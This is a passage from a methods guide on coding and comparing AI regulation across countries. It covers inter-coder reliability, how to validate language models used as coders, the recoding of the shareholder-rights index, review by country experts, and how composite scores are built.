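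Other studies mention double coding without giving a result. Serra (2025), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes 52 documents on AI governance from eight jurisdictions and states that double-coding and reconciliation logs "established" inter-coder reliability, but the description includes no figure. Double coding makes it possible to measure reliability, but without a figure readers can't tell whether agreement was high or low.

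In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), two annotators assessed online tools that help companies work out their duties under the Act, then resolved their differences and reported only the agreed codes. The paper explains that it calculated no agreement statistic because the task was light and the annotations few. A kappa from so few cases would have been imprecise, but the paper could have reported the number of initial matches in one sentence.

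Qualitative papers often don't report agreement between coders. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025) cites a finding by McDonald and colleagues that only one in nine does.

Schwab and colleagues assigned one researcher to each jurisdiction, so they had no agreement between coders to report. They could still measure it by having a second coder recode a sample of the records. At ten minutes a record, a sample of 118 would take about 20 hours, plus the time needed to repeat the searches behind any confirmed absences in it.

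## Using language models as coders

A language model could propose codes for the whole middle-powers dataset in less time than a person needs to recode a fifth of it. How much evidence a project needs before relying on a model depends on what the project uses it for.

A model can search texts for candidate passages, which people then read and code. It can propose codes, which a person confirms or corrects. Or it can assign the final codes, with nobody checking them.

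| Use | Most damaging error | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate passages | A missed provision, because nobody will read it | Share of provisions found, compared with people who read the whole texts without the model's list |
| Proposing codes | A plausible wrong code that the checker accepts | Accuracy of the checked codes, compared with codes from people who never saw the proposals |
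| Assigning final codes | Any error, because nobody corrects it | Rates of false and missed findings for each criterion and language |

The same model can be good at flagging passages for people to check and bad at coding them without review. Suppose it flags 100 passages, including all 50 that contain a reporting duty. If people check the list, they spend a few extra hours reading the 50 false flags. If nobody checks it, the project reports twice as many duties as exist.

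### Model proposals in the middle-powers dataset

Schwab and colleagues used models for the first two purposes. Of their 587 provision records, researchers extracted 116 by hand, 373 with a model's help, and 98 from translated text, also with a model's help. Claude Opus located candidate provisions and proposed values for the coded fields. A researcher compared each provision with the primary source and confirmed or corrected every field before accepting the record. Every model-assisted record has a confidence flag, and where an outside expert contradicted a code, the expert's judgment was used. The translated texts were also back-translated.

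These are good safeguards, but the researcher checking each record starts from the provisions the model proposed. This check will remove false provisions but miss any in sections the model skipped. This matters most for the 205 confirmed absences. To test them, someone would have to read a sample of those texts in full without the model's list.

In their statement on model use, the researchers don't report how many fields they corrected. That number would be worth publishing, although it is hard to interpret alone. If they changed only one field in 200, the model may have been very accurate, or the checkers may have stopped looking closely.

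Claude also helped draft the first version of the coding guide and check the paper's figures against the dataset. The team revised the guide many times, which probably removed most early misunderstandings. Still, a later check by the same model may repeat an earlier mistake.

### What a checker misses

Suppose a model proposes the label "enforceable soft law" for a ministry's recommendation, but the ministry can't enforce anything. Someone coding the recommendation from scratch would have to look up the ministry's powers, while someone who sees the model's label first may accept it because it sounds plausible.

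In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label themes in quotations from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions weren't any faster, but most groups were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels to grade the model, its measured accuracy rose. A project will inflate a model's measured accuracy in the same way if it tests the model against codes from people who saw the model's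 suggestions first.

Both experiments used online workers, and neither involved laws, so legal researchers may be less swayed by suggestions. But a wrong code for legal force can more easily look plausible than a wrong number in a table.

The simplest remedy is to let people code first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of multilingual text labelling, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgement. The model still helped by finding examples that people had overlooked. But this order gives up most of the time savings, since a person has to code everything.

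As a compromise that takes less work, people can code a random fifth of the records without seeing the model's proposals, then check its proposals for the rest. The coordinator can also plant wrong proposals. If a checker catches 14 of 20, roughly 30 percent of similar errors are getting through. Accepting a proposal should take as much work as correcting it. For example, the checker could be required to paste in the deciding passage either way.

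### Scores without human coders

Ria's *AI Regulation Map* is a website that uses Claude instead of human coders to score 196 countries from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, such as regulation status and enforcement level. Each score is the average of four sub-indicators, so a full round requires 3,920 judgements, which would take people about 650 hours at ten minutes each. Claude does the research and scoring in a monthly run, and Ria, a software engineer in Chile, maintains the site alone.

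A score of 5 means that a country matches the two or three most advanced jurisdictions in the world at the time of scoring. A country's score can therefore fall even if its laws have not changed. Suppose a country's sub-indicators for enforcement are 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5. The leading jurisdictions then introduce routine audits, and in the next run the country's scores are 4, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 3.0. A reader would probably assume that the country had weakened its enforcement.

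The monthly run also covers only countries whose records are old or have low confidence. Two countries with identical laws could therefore get different scores if Claude compared one with the leading countries in June and the other with a different set of leaders in September. A fixed description of each score level would prevent this, although more countries would reach 5 over time.

Ria acknowledges that the scores are unaudited and that the model can misread or miss things, especially in multilingual material. Ria also discloses having no policy background and designing most of the method with Claude's help. The site publishes its prompt, sources, reasoning and monthly snapshots, so an outside team could test the method by coding a random sample of countries blind. Until someone does, the map is useful for finding laws but is poor evidence that one country regulates more strictly than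 another.

Errors can go unnoticed even when a model's codes match across two passes. In a smaller study, *Silent on Code?*, Ho, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to code guidance on generative AI at 27 Canadian universities and polytechnics. The model then coded eight institutions again after reading their main documents in full, and 191 of 216 codes (88.4 percent) matched. The researchers warn that this "shows consistency, not validity", because the same system did both passes and could see its earlier work.

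Of the 22 changes to codes on an ordered scale, 21 were increases. Random errors would have gone in both directions. The first pass had relied partly on search extracts, which left out relevant guidance. Ho and colleagues therefore had the model read the main documents of the remaining institutions in full, and they flagged every code that still relied on an extract.

### How models compare with human coders

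The test most similar to comparing AI laws comes from US unemployment insurance, where Department of Labor lawyers spend months compiling tables that compare every state's laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions that an earlier paper had drawn from those tables. Two of the tools were commercial, and some of the researchers had helped build the third, STARA.

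| Tool | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | Real "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after rechecking the lawyers' answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Westlaw's "yes" answers were no more reliable than answering yes to every question, so its 91 percent is less useful for finding candidates than it looks. Its 300-character limit also forced the researchers to shorten the background to each question, which may have lowered its score. Lexis+ missed about seven in ten real cases, so its failure to find a case was weak evidence that none existed.

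STARA's score rose to 92 percent because many of its apparent errors were omissions by the lawyers. For example, it found nine of the ten states that the lawyers listed as letting unemployed people start a business while drawing benefits, and five that they had not listed. One of the five, Minnesota, has an equivalent programme under a different name, so whether it counts depends on the coding guide. The corrected score may be too high, since the researchers focused their rechecks on answers where STARA and the lawyers differed. Any errors they shared would still have counted as correct. The researchers made no such corrections for the commercial tools, so the 92 percent isn't comparable with the other two figures.

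These questions were all about American law in English, but even there accuracy can vary by jurisdiction. In *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), which introduced the questions, a model's baseline score ranged from 0.316 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. Newer tools do better, but coders still can't assume that one average error rate fits every legal code. Translation is another source of variation. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites 2023 research in which multilingual models performed poorly in languages with little training data. Current models have probably improved, but a team coding Amharic or Khmer law would need its own test.

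Results for political texts are more encouraging. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares 13 models with three doctoral students. It takes one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, which the models and students answered for the same 100 texts. On the seven questions where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' alpha fell to 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

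The students' agreement varied widely by criterion, with an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. When the researchers rewrote one vague coding guide, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also improved. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complex.

Matching these students is easier than matching a calibrated legal team. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the students had no training or pilot and couldn't discuss cases. One of the models tested, GPT-5.5, had also helped write the coding guides, which could have made the guides easier for models to apply.

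Legal material can be harder for people too. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied how Reddit users respond to AI-generated legal advice. Two doctoral researchers in law recoded 30 posts and 89 reactions, and their kappa for a reaction's stance was 0.66. The model's kappa against their settled codes was 0.74, but this doesn't show that the model did better than the researchers, because they had already resolved their disagreements in the settled codes. On types of risk, the overlap between the two researchers' codes was only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can hardly validate a model on such a criterion until people agree on what it means.

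### Why agreement between models proves little

Running one model three times doesn't produce three independent coders, because each run uses the same parameters and prompt and so has the same tendency to choose each code. Repeated runs can reveal unstable answers, which occur mostly where the model gives several codes a reasonable chance, but they can't reveal a mistake the model makes consistently. For example, if the model misreads the German "soll" as a mere recommendation 95 percent of the time, all three runs will make that mistake in about 86 percent of cases.

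Two models may also share errors, because developers train them on much of the same public text. If many summaries wrongly claim that SB 53 covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, both models may repeat the claim. Suppose each model misses 10 percent of 50 real provisions. If their errors were independent, they would both miss only 0.5 of the 50 on average. If they share all their errors, they will both miss the same five and agree on all 50.

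*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) found signs of such shared tendencies in a study where coders could give each message several codes. It measured overlap as the number of codes two coders both assigned, divided by the number that either assigned. Overlap averaged about 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between people and models, while pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. Nakamura and colleagues found no such gap, possibly because their coders answered one yes-or-no question at a time. A policy project can't know in advance which of these results its criteria will produce.

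Disagreement between models is more useful. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed much more on texts on which the students also disagreed, and recommend sending those texts to people first. This is a good way to find ambiguous provisions, but people also need to read a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, because disagreement doesn't reveal errors the models share. *CrossLex* (2026), a set of questions comparing the law of different jurisdictions, used agreement among models only as a first filter. Two legally trained reviewers, assigned by jurisdiction, then independently checked every item that passed.

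### A validation procedure

A team can validate a model in seven steps:

1. Fix the coding guide, the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. "Claude" isn't specific enough, since Schwab and colleagues used Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0 in one project.
2. Draw a random sample within each language, with enough cases for each criterion. Include texts in which the model found nothing, and leave out any passage used to develop the prompt.
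3. Have two people code the sample independently without seeing the model's answers, and settle their differences.
4. Compare the settled codes with the model's, and return to the law wherever they differ. Recheck some of the matches as well, so that corrections don't only favour the model.
5. For each language and criterion, calculate sensitivity, the share of real provisions that the model flags, and specificity, the share of other provisions that it correctly leaves unflagged. Publish the counts too.
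6. Decide separately for each field whether the model may find passages, propose codes or assign them.
7. Test again after any change to the model, prompt, settings, coding guide or format of the texts.

Sensitivity is the harder rate to measure because it depends only on provisions that have the feature. With 20 such provisions, a sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. Compute-reporting rules are so rare that a project may not find 20 across all its countries. In that case, people should code every candidate, and the project should use the model only to search for additional candidates.

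The retest in step 7 is necessary even if a new model is as accurate as the old one. Two versions that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree on up to 20 percent of yes-or-no codes if they make different mistakes. If the team changes versions halfway through, these disagreements can look like differences between countries. Changing the prompt has similar risks, and Carvão and colleagues caution that commercial models' policy analyses vary with both prompt and model.

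Companies withdraw old versions of their models, and then nobody can repeat the coding done with them. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, avoids this problem if the team keeps a copy. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, recent medium and large open models performed about as well as the leading commercial ones. With either kind of model, the team should save the raw answers and the quotations given to support them. A simple program can check that each quotation appears in the saved text of the law, but a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the code.

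### Correcting a total

Once a team knows a model's error rates, it can correct a count. Suppose a model flags 60 of 200 provisions as reporting duties, with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity:

true number = (flagged − (1 − specificity) × total) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimated number of real duties is (60 − 0.1 × 200) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 40/0.8 = 50. If there are 50 real duties, the model correctly flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 15 of the other 150 provisions, for a total of 60.

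The corrected estimate depends heavily on the error rates. If the team measured specificity on 100 provisions, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. A specificity of 84 percent would give an estimate of 38, and 96 percent would give 60. The team should publish this range along with the estimate of 50.

The team can instead correct the count directly from a random sample. Suppose people code 40 of the 200 provisions and find 10 duties, while the model flagged 12 in the same 40. An overcount of two in a fifth of the provisions implies about ten in all 200, so the team subtracts ten from the model's total of 60 and again gets 50. This method doesn't use error rates from other texts, but with a sample of only 40 provisions, the margin of error is about 17 duties either way.

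Some provisions may have no settled answer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting bounds, counting every ambiguous provision first as "no" and then as "yes". If 44 provisions are clearly duties and 12 are ambiguous, the project reports between 44 and 56 duties.

Error rates that differ between languages can distort a comparison even when the total is about right. Suppose the model flags 30 of 100 provisions in texts the team can read and 30 of 100 in translated texts. Sensitivity is 90 percent for both groups, but specificity is 95 percent for the first and 85 percent for the second. Correcting each group with its own rates gives about 29 and 20 provisions. Correcting both with the average specificity of 90 percent gives 25 each, which barely changes the total but hides the difference between the groups.

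The correction estimates how many flags are wrong but not which ones, so it can't fix any single country's code. If Chile has one flagged provision, there is a 75 percent chance that the flag is correct, since 45 of the 60 flags are, but Chile's law either contains the reporting duty or doesn't. For a country with ten provisions and no flags, the formula gives −1.25 duties, which is impossible. To find out what either country requires, someone has to read its law.

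## Checking whether agreed codes are correct

Suppose a coding guide defines a compute-reporting rule as any law that contains a compute threshold. Five well-trained coders apply it to California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI law, and all enter "yes" for both. They agree on every other law too, so their kappa is 1. Yet neither law requires anyone to report computing power, so a reader who trusts these codes will be wrong about both. More training won't help, because the coders already follow the guide perfectly.

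Calibration can even introduce such errors. Suppose coders keep disagreeing about ten borderline laws, six of which contain a reporting duty. The team adds a rule that doubtful cases count as "no". Agreement on the ten rises to 100 percent, but the project misses all six duties. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) criticises a common practice of this kind, in which researchers improve their coding until agreement reaches an arbitrary threshold, then resolve the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis. This can severely bias their estimates.

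To find these errors, a team has to compare its codes with something other than its own coders' opinions.

### Recoding from the law

A dispute in company law shows how much a fresh reading can change. In 1998 the economist Rafael La Porta and three co-authors published "Law and Finance", which scored 49 countries from 0 to 6 on how well their law protects shareholders. A country got one point for each of six rules its law contained. The rules let shareholders vote by mail, kept shares tradable before a meeting, required a method of electing directors that gives minority shareholders a chance of a seat, gave oppressed minorities a remedy, gave shareholders the first right to buy new shares, and let holders of 10 percent or less call a special meeting. Well over 100 published papers later used this "antidirector rights index".

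Holger Spamann of Harvard Law School then coded the law again for 46 of the countries. *'Law and Finance' Revisited* (Spamann 2008) explains that the original team had collected its data without lawyers, mainly from secondary sources such as an accounting firm's guides to doing business abroad. Spamann sent a questionnaire to leading local lawyers, often followed up with many rounds of questions, and checked all the answers against the countries' own legal materials. He kept the original definitions but wrote a 15-page protocol for applying them, and he documented the law behind each code in a 197-page appendix. He left out Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe because he found no suitable lawyer there who would answer.

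The scores changed for 33 of the 46 countries, and the correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. The journal version, *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (Spamann, 2010), reports the same two figures. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest. Germany rose from 1 to 4.

The errors also tended to exaggerate the difference between countries with common law, the tradition that began in England, and countries with civil law, the tradition of continental Europe. Scores rose in 24 of the 25 corrected civil-law countries and fell in five of the eight corrected common-law countries. For these 46 countries, the common-law average fell from 4.1 to 3.9 and the civil-law average rose from 2.4 to 3.6. The gap between the two groups, which had made the index famous, shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3.

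Many of the old codes were defensible on their own. Austria and Germany have almost identical provisions on the first right to buy new shares, but the original team gave the point only to Austria. Finland and the United States both let companies choose a voting method that helps minority shareholders without making it the default, but only the United States got the point. The definitions didn't specify whether an optional rule counts, so a coder could have justified either answer, as long as both countries got the same one.

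The errors were worst where coders had to use judgment. By Spamann's reading, 44 of the 46 countries gave oppressed minority shareholders a remedy that met the definition, but the original team had credited only 24 with one. The correlation between old and new codes was 0.22 for that rule, compared with 0.98 for the percentage of shares needed to call a meeting, which coders can copy from a statute.

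Spamann then repeated some of the best-known studies with the corrected scores.

| Earlier finding | Result with the corrected scores |
|---|---|
| Common-law countries protect shareholders better | No statistically significant difference |
| Where protection is better, large shareholders own less of each company | Depends on which countries and controls the test includes |
| Where protection is better, stock markets are larger | No significant link, and a negative estimate in three of six tests |
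| Better protection softened currency falls in the Asian financial crisis of 1997 | No link |
| Better protection goes with more efficient investment | Broadly holds |

His conclusion that the second finding can't be replicated is too strong. With the 39 countries of the original test, the corrected index gives a statistically significant estimate that is almost the same as the old one (−0.039 against −0.038). The result disappears once he adds Uruguay and Venezuela and uses an updated measure of creditors' rights. A separate comparison of companies without a controlling shareholder also finds no clear difference. The finding is fragile, which is a good reason to distrust it, but coding errors alone didn't produce it.

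Three of the original authors, writing with Simeon Djankov, responded to an early draft by revising the index. They accepted most of the corrections, and Spamann counts only eight values in their published version that he still considers inaccurate. But they also changed some definitions, and common-law countries again scored higher. For example, a country now lost the point on tradable shares only if its law explicitly let companies block trading before a meeting. It kept the point if companies could do the same thing under a general freedom to write their own charters. Spamann objects, with good reason, that this scores the law's wording instead of its effect. By then the dispute was almost entirely about what the index should measure, which can't be settled by rereading the statutes.

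A project also can't prove its codes correct by showing that its scores predict outcomes. The old index predicted stock-market outcomes even though it had the wrong score for most countries. Djankov, La Porta and colleagues also built a new index with law firms in 72 countries, and they report that it predicts such outcomes and generally works better than the old one. It may well be the better measure, but those results don't establish that its scores are correct.

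An AI policy project can run a small version of this test in its final blind recoding by including a few whole countries and recording the direction of every difference. Checking five countries would almost certainly have revealed the problem with the shareholder index, because 33 of its 46 scores were wrong and the chance of finding only correct scores in a random draw of five was about one in a thousand. If the test finds errors, the team fixes the codes and reruns its main findings, because scattered errors may not change a comparison but errors that favour one group can create a false difference.

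### Comparing codes with a master coding

A master coding is a set of codes that a project treats as correct for a few test documents. Making one takes less work than recoding whole countries, and a team can use the same documents to test every new coder.

The Comparative Manifesto Project, which estimates parties' policy positions from their election programmes, has "gold standard" codes for a sample of manifestos. Its coders assign each statement in a manifesto to a policy category, and nearly every manifesto has had only one coder. In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) asked trained coders to code the sample manifestos. The researchers first estimated how reliable the coders and the categories were. They then compared the test codes with the gold standard and examined how the errors affected the left-right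 scale, the project's most widely used index. They found misclassification to be a serious and systemic problem and recommended that the project simplify its categories significantly.

The second comparison produces a misclassification matrix, which, unlike a kappa, shows how often coders put passages from one category into each of the others. The table is an invented example for 100 provisions that use computing power.

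| Master code | Coder: compute report | Coder: threshold notice | Coder: scope threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute report | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Threshold notice | 3 | 15 | 2 | 20 |
| Scope threshold | 0 | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 11 | 31 | 58 | 100 |

The coder is right on 79 of the 100 provisions. Of the 21 errors, 14 are in one cell, where the coder mistook scope thresholds for threshold notices, perhaps because an incident report shows that its sender is above the threshold. If every coder makes that mistake, they will agree, and only a comparison with the master coding will reveal it.

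How much an error matters depends on what the project calculates. Compute reports and threshold notices both count as compute-reporting rules, so the five mix-ups between them don't change the total, but the errors on the 14 scope thresholds do. The coder finds 42 compute-reporting rules, 40 percent more than the 30 in the master coding.

When coders disagree with the master codes, the master codes may be wrong. If the coders' answers also differ from one another, the coders were probably careless or the rule is vague. If trained coders who worked alone all give the same answer, and it differs from the master code, somebody should reread the law before correcting them. Having experts write the master codes doesn't guarantee that the codes are correct. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) point out in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* that researchers generally consider expert coding the most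 valid method, although it is inherently difficult to replicate or to check for reliability. Large numbers of non-experts gave them results comparable to those of experts on political texts.

If the makers of a master coding used the project's guide, their coding can only show whether coders apply the guide correctly. All five coders in the opening example would have passed. To test the guide itself, a lawyer who hasn't read it can answer this question in plain words for about ten laws: "What, if anything, must a company tell the government about its computing power?" If the lawyer answers "nothing" for a law that the master coding labels a "compute-reporting rule", the guide's definition is wrong.

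### Review by country experts

People who know a country's law can find errors that a foreign team couldn't suspect, such as missing a decree or counting a bill that died in committee. Schwab and colleagues relied on interviews for three jurisdictions and comments on a written report for the other seventeen. The paper doesn't name the interviewees, so readers can't judge how much each one knew.

The experts also explained the codes they checked. The Canadian interviewee said that the country's voluntary AI code has little influence because the major developers of the most advanced models haven't signed it. Two Chilean experts didn't expect their country's AI bill to advance in its present form, because the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it. The review for Switzerland said that the country has few rules because it relies on the EU AI Act applying beyond the EU's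 borders. These explanations change what a reader should conclude from the codes, though they don't make any code wrong.

Single-country experts would have missed the mismatch between Austria and Germany, because an Austrian lawyer would have accepted Austria's point and a German lawyer could have accepted Germany's zero. To catch such mismatches, someone has to sort the dataset by field and read similar provisions side by side, or ask one expert to review two neighbouring countries.

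Reviewers who see the finished codes may also adapt their reading of the law to fit them. Spamann describes a survey by the economists Marco Pagano and Paolo Volpin, who wanted to extend the shareholder index to later years. They sent legal experts and practitioners a table with the definitions, the old values for their country and an empty column for current values. The respondents pointed out eight errors, but given Spamann's totals, at least 49 of the 276 yes-or-no values in his sample must have changed. He thinks the respondents most likely interpreted the vague definitions in whatever way made the old values right.

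This wasn't an experiment, and the comparison exaggerates the effect. Pagano and Volpin had asked what had changed in the law, and people answered that question. Some of the 49 changes also depend on how Spamann read the definitions. Still, sending an expert a finished report and asking for comments is much the same method, and the expert's silence is weak evidence that the codes are right.

Spamann's procedure avoids most of the problem. Local lawyers explained the law, and he assigned the codes centrally under one protocol. An AI policy project can do the same by questioning local experts before showing them any of its work. It can ask, for example, "If a model causes serious harm, whom must its developer tell, under which article, and what happens if it doesn't?" The team then codes the answer and compares the result with its existing code. If experts who help for free don't have time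 for a long questionnaire, three or four questions on the fields behind the main findings are enough, including one about a provision the team believes is absent. The team can show them the report after they answer.

The team also needs a rule for disagreements with the expert. The expert should normally prevail on whether a decree is in force, but may use a term that the guide defines, such as "soft law", differently from the guide. According to the expert review for the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI works as hard law in practice, because a licensed bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues kept the code "soft law" and reported the comment separately. Changing the code for the Emirates alone would have given it a different meaning there than in the other nineteen jurisdictions.

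### Changing the framework

A coding scheme can pass all of these checks even if its categories favour one country. The middle-powers framework, which draws on EU law, is an example. Schwab and colleagues compare legal definitions of general-purpose AI on six features, such as large scale and the ability to do a variety of tasks. The EU's definitions cover all six, Australia's cover five, and no other jurisdiction's cover more than four.

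To reduce this bias, the researchers set a lower threshold for systemic risk than EU law does and accepted definitions of narrower classes, such as generative AI, on the same terms as definitions of the whole class. Both steps let more instruments from other countries into the dataset, but neither changes the list of six features.

Dropping or reweighting features would not change the result either, because the EU has all six and will be first or tied for first under any weights. The result can change only if someone adds a feature that the EU lacks.

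Schwab and colleagues treat a missing penalty as a gap in a duty to report incidents. But India's AI guidelines propose an incident database without the threat of penalties, and a committee of India's central bank wants a "tolerant, good-faith approach" so that firms report incidents early. A coder who started from the Indian documents might score protection from punishment as a strength and the EU's fines as a gap. Schwab and colleagues also count only duties triggered by actual harm. South Korea's voluntary guidelines for financial firms ask for a report as soon as an incident threatens to become systemic, and a framework built around early warning would give Korea credit for that.

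The revised shareholder index may have had the same kind of bias. It gave a point to countries where shareholders can challenge decisions that are "unfair, prejudicial, oppressive, or abusive", terms that come from English company law. A country whose law protects the same interest in other words might not get that point, although Spamann objects to the terms for a different reason, that they are too vague to apply consistently.

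Schwab and colleagues found that rules mostly address what AI produces and how people use it, and seldom the models themselves. Twelve instruments had qualified for inclusion only through an output-based definition, and they could have created this finding. The rerun without them tested only for that effect, and the finding held, which is good evidence that the inclusion rule alone didn't produce it.

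They report that removing the twelve made the pattern sharper and shifted the remaining texts towards rules on models. If the pattern is that few rules address models, that shift should have weakened it. Publishing the counts from before and after the removal would clear this up.

The rerun does not remove the bias towards the EU, because the team still measured the other 89 instruments against the same six features and searched them for the same four subjects. This also affects the finding that countries have converged on those subjects, since the search could show that a country lacked one of the four but not that several countries shared a fifth. The researchers note that much national AI policy aims at getting a share of the benefits, through skills, access to computing power and support for local languages, and that for many governments this is the more pressing half of the question.

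A modest test would be to give ten instruments from, say, Japan, Kenya and Singapore to two researchers who haven't seen the framework. They would list every duty they find and sort the duties into their own groups. If most of the duties fit the framework's original subjects, the framework works for those countries too. If a third of them don't, the project should either add categories or state that the framework measures how closely other countries resemble the EU.

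### When practice differs from the text

A code can correctly describe the law and still mislead a company about what it has to do. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in binding law. But their Japanese interviewee said that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The example was the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The government issued guidance that didn't name its target, but everyone understood whom it meant. Companies face another form of pressure under Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which requires tests and checks before release. The guideline creates no legally enforceable duty, but a supplier that wants government contracts has to comply.

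The researchers report that they couldn't have found this with their method alone, because laws and guidelines state their legal form but seldom describe how people respond to them. It came up only where an expert volunteered it or someone asked.

| Instrument | What the text shows | What an expert reported |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, ministry guidance | Not binding | Companies treat it as an order |
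| UAE, central bank guidance on AI | Not binding | A bank that ignores it risks its licence |
| Chile, consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency | Not binding | Chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI |
| Canada, voluntary AI code | Not binding | It carries little weight because major developers haven't signed |

The Chilean claim is the easiest to check, since anyone can look at a few websites. The Japanese claim is one person's generalisation, and the example given comes from another industry. It may well be right, but it isn't evidence that AI companies obey every ministry guideline.

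One of two reasonable ways to deal with this is to code only the text and say so wherever the results appear, for example with the heading "what published rules require" instead of "how strictly countries regulate AI". Readers can then look up the passage behind every code, and the project treats all countries the same way. The drawback is that Japan and Canada look alike in the table even though, if the experts are right, their guidance has very different effects.

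Alternatively, the project can leave the code for legal force as it is and add a practice field with its own source and date. The entry should specify the type of source, such as a record of fines, a count of incident reports or an interview. The field also needs the value "not investigated". If a team upgrades Japan because it happened to interview someone there, other countries will look weaker only because nobody asked. The field must cover binding law too, since authorities may not enforce it. Schwab and colleagues record the powers each body has on paper, but not its staff, budget or technical skill.

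Neither solution works for unpublished defence rules, because even an expert who knows them may not be free to describe them. The correct entry is "cannot be observed", but coders can still record the published exemption that leaves military AI to those rules. South Korea's AI law, for example, exempts systems used only for national defence or security and leaves the details to a published decree.

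Coding only the legal text is the better default for a small team, because a field for practice is worth having only if somebody asks the same question about every country. Researchers who want to know whether laws change behaviour need law and practice coded separately in any case. Spamann found that the original shareholder index had mixed them. The law in both Germany and the United States let companies decide whether shareholders had to deposit their shares before a meeting, but the index scored the two countries differently because German companies often required it and American companies didn't. An investor might have found that score useful, but a study that used it to test whether the law influences what companies do would partly have been comparing corporate practice with itself.

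## Turning codes into comparisons and keeping them current

Once a team has settled its codes, it can publish them as a full table, a count, one category per country, or a score.

| Form | Useful for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Table of codes | Looking up what a law requires | With 20 countries and ten fields, readers face 200 cells and no summary |
| Count | Showing how common a rule is | The number depends on what counts as one unit |
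| Category per country | Comparing countries on one question | Differences within a category disappear |
| Score | Ranking countries and testing statistical links | The weights decide the order, and so can small errors |

For compute reporting, a category is usually the best summary. The values could be "compute report", "threshold notice", "scope threshold only", "confirmed absent" and "not searched". South Korea would be coded "scope threshold only". The EU is harder to code because it has both a threshold notice and a compute report on request. Under a rule such as "use the duty that applies without a request", it would be coded "threshold notice". The coding guide should contain that rule before anyone sees the results, and the summary should link directly to the full table.

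### What provision counts measure

Suppose one section of country A's law requires developers above a threshold to report their compute, the location of their machines and their safety test results, or pay a fine. Country B has a voluntary guideline with four sections. Three recommend reporting the same three things, and the fourth recommends naming a contact person. Schwab and colleagues create one record per section and party, so under their rule A has one provision and B has four. A chart of these counts would make B look stricter, although companies there can ignore all four sections.

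If Country A's legislature divided its section into three without changing the duties, its section count would triple. Counting duties instead of sections helps a little, but coders then have to decide whether reporting the amount and location of compute is one duty or two.

Percentages of provisions have the same weakness. In Schwab and colleagues' dataset, 22 percent of provisions are in binding law. If drafters had divided the non-binding content into half as many provisions, the binding share would have been 36 percent.

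Counts of laws, such as Stanford HAI's, have a similar problem. It is safer to count the jurisdictions that have at least one duty of a defined kind, because dividing a section doesn't change that number.

### From document type to score in the Global Index

The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI is built on 68,138 data points from 135 countries, or about 500 per country. Adeleke and colleagues combine them like this:

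score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

AI policy covers government documents and programmes on 17 subjects, such as children's rights and safety. The data on enabling conditions come from other organisations and cover matters such as the rule of law, phone affordability and the share of low-carbon electricity. The index groups all of this into five equally weighted dimensions. The weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 are adapted from those of the first edition, which the index's own team set by dividing up 100 points.

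The penalty cuts a country's score by 4 percent for one documented case of its government using AI in a way the index treats as unacceptable, such as social scoring, and by up to 10 percent for four or more cases. It affected 35 countries. Because only publicly documented cases count, a secretive government can escape the penalty, and Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence is harder to find where information is restricted.

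A country can get up to 22 points on each of the 17 subjects. Six are for programmes, at two points each. The other 16 are for policy documents, and up to 12 of those depend only on the type of document and whether it is binding. A law gets 12 if it is binding and 11 if it isn't. A policy, strategy or white paper apparently gets 11 or 10 on the same basis, a guideline gets 7 and a draft gets 1. The last four points are for applying across sectors, consulting stakeholders, providing for implementation and covering the subject's themes.

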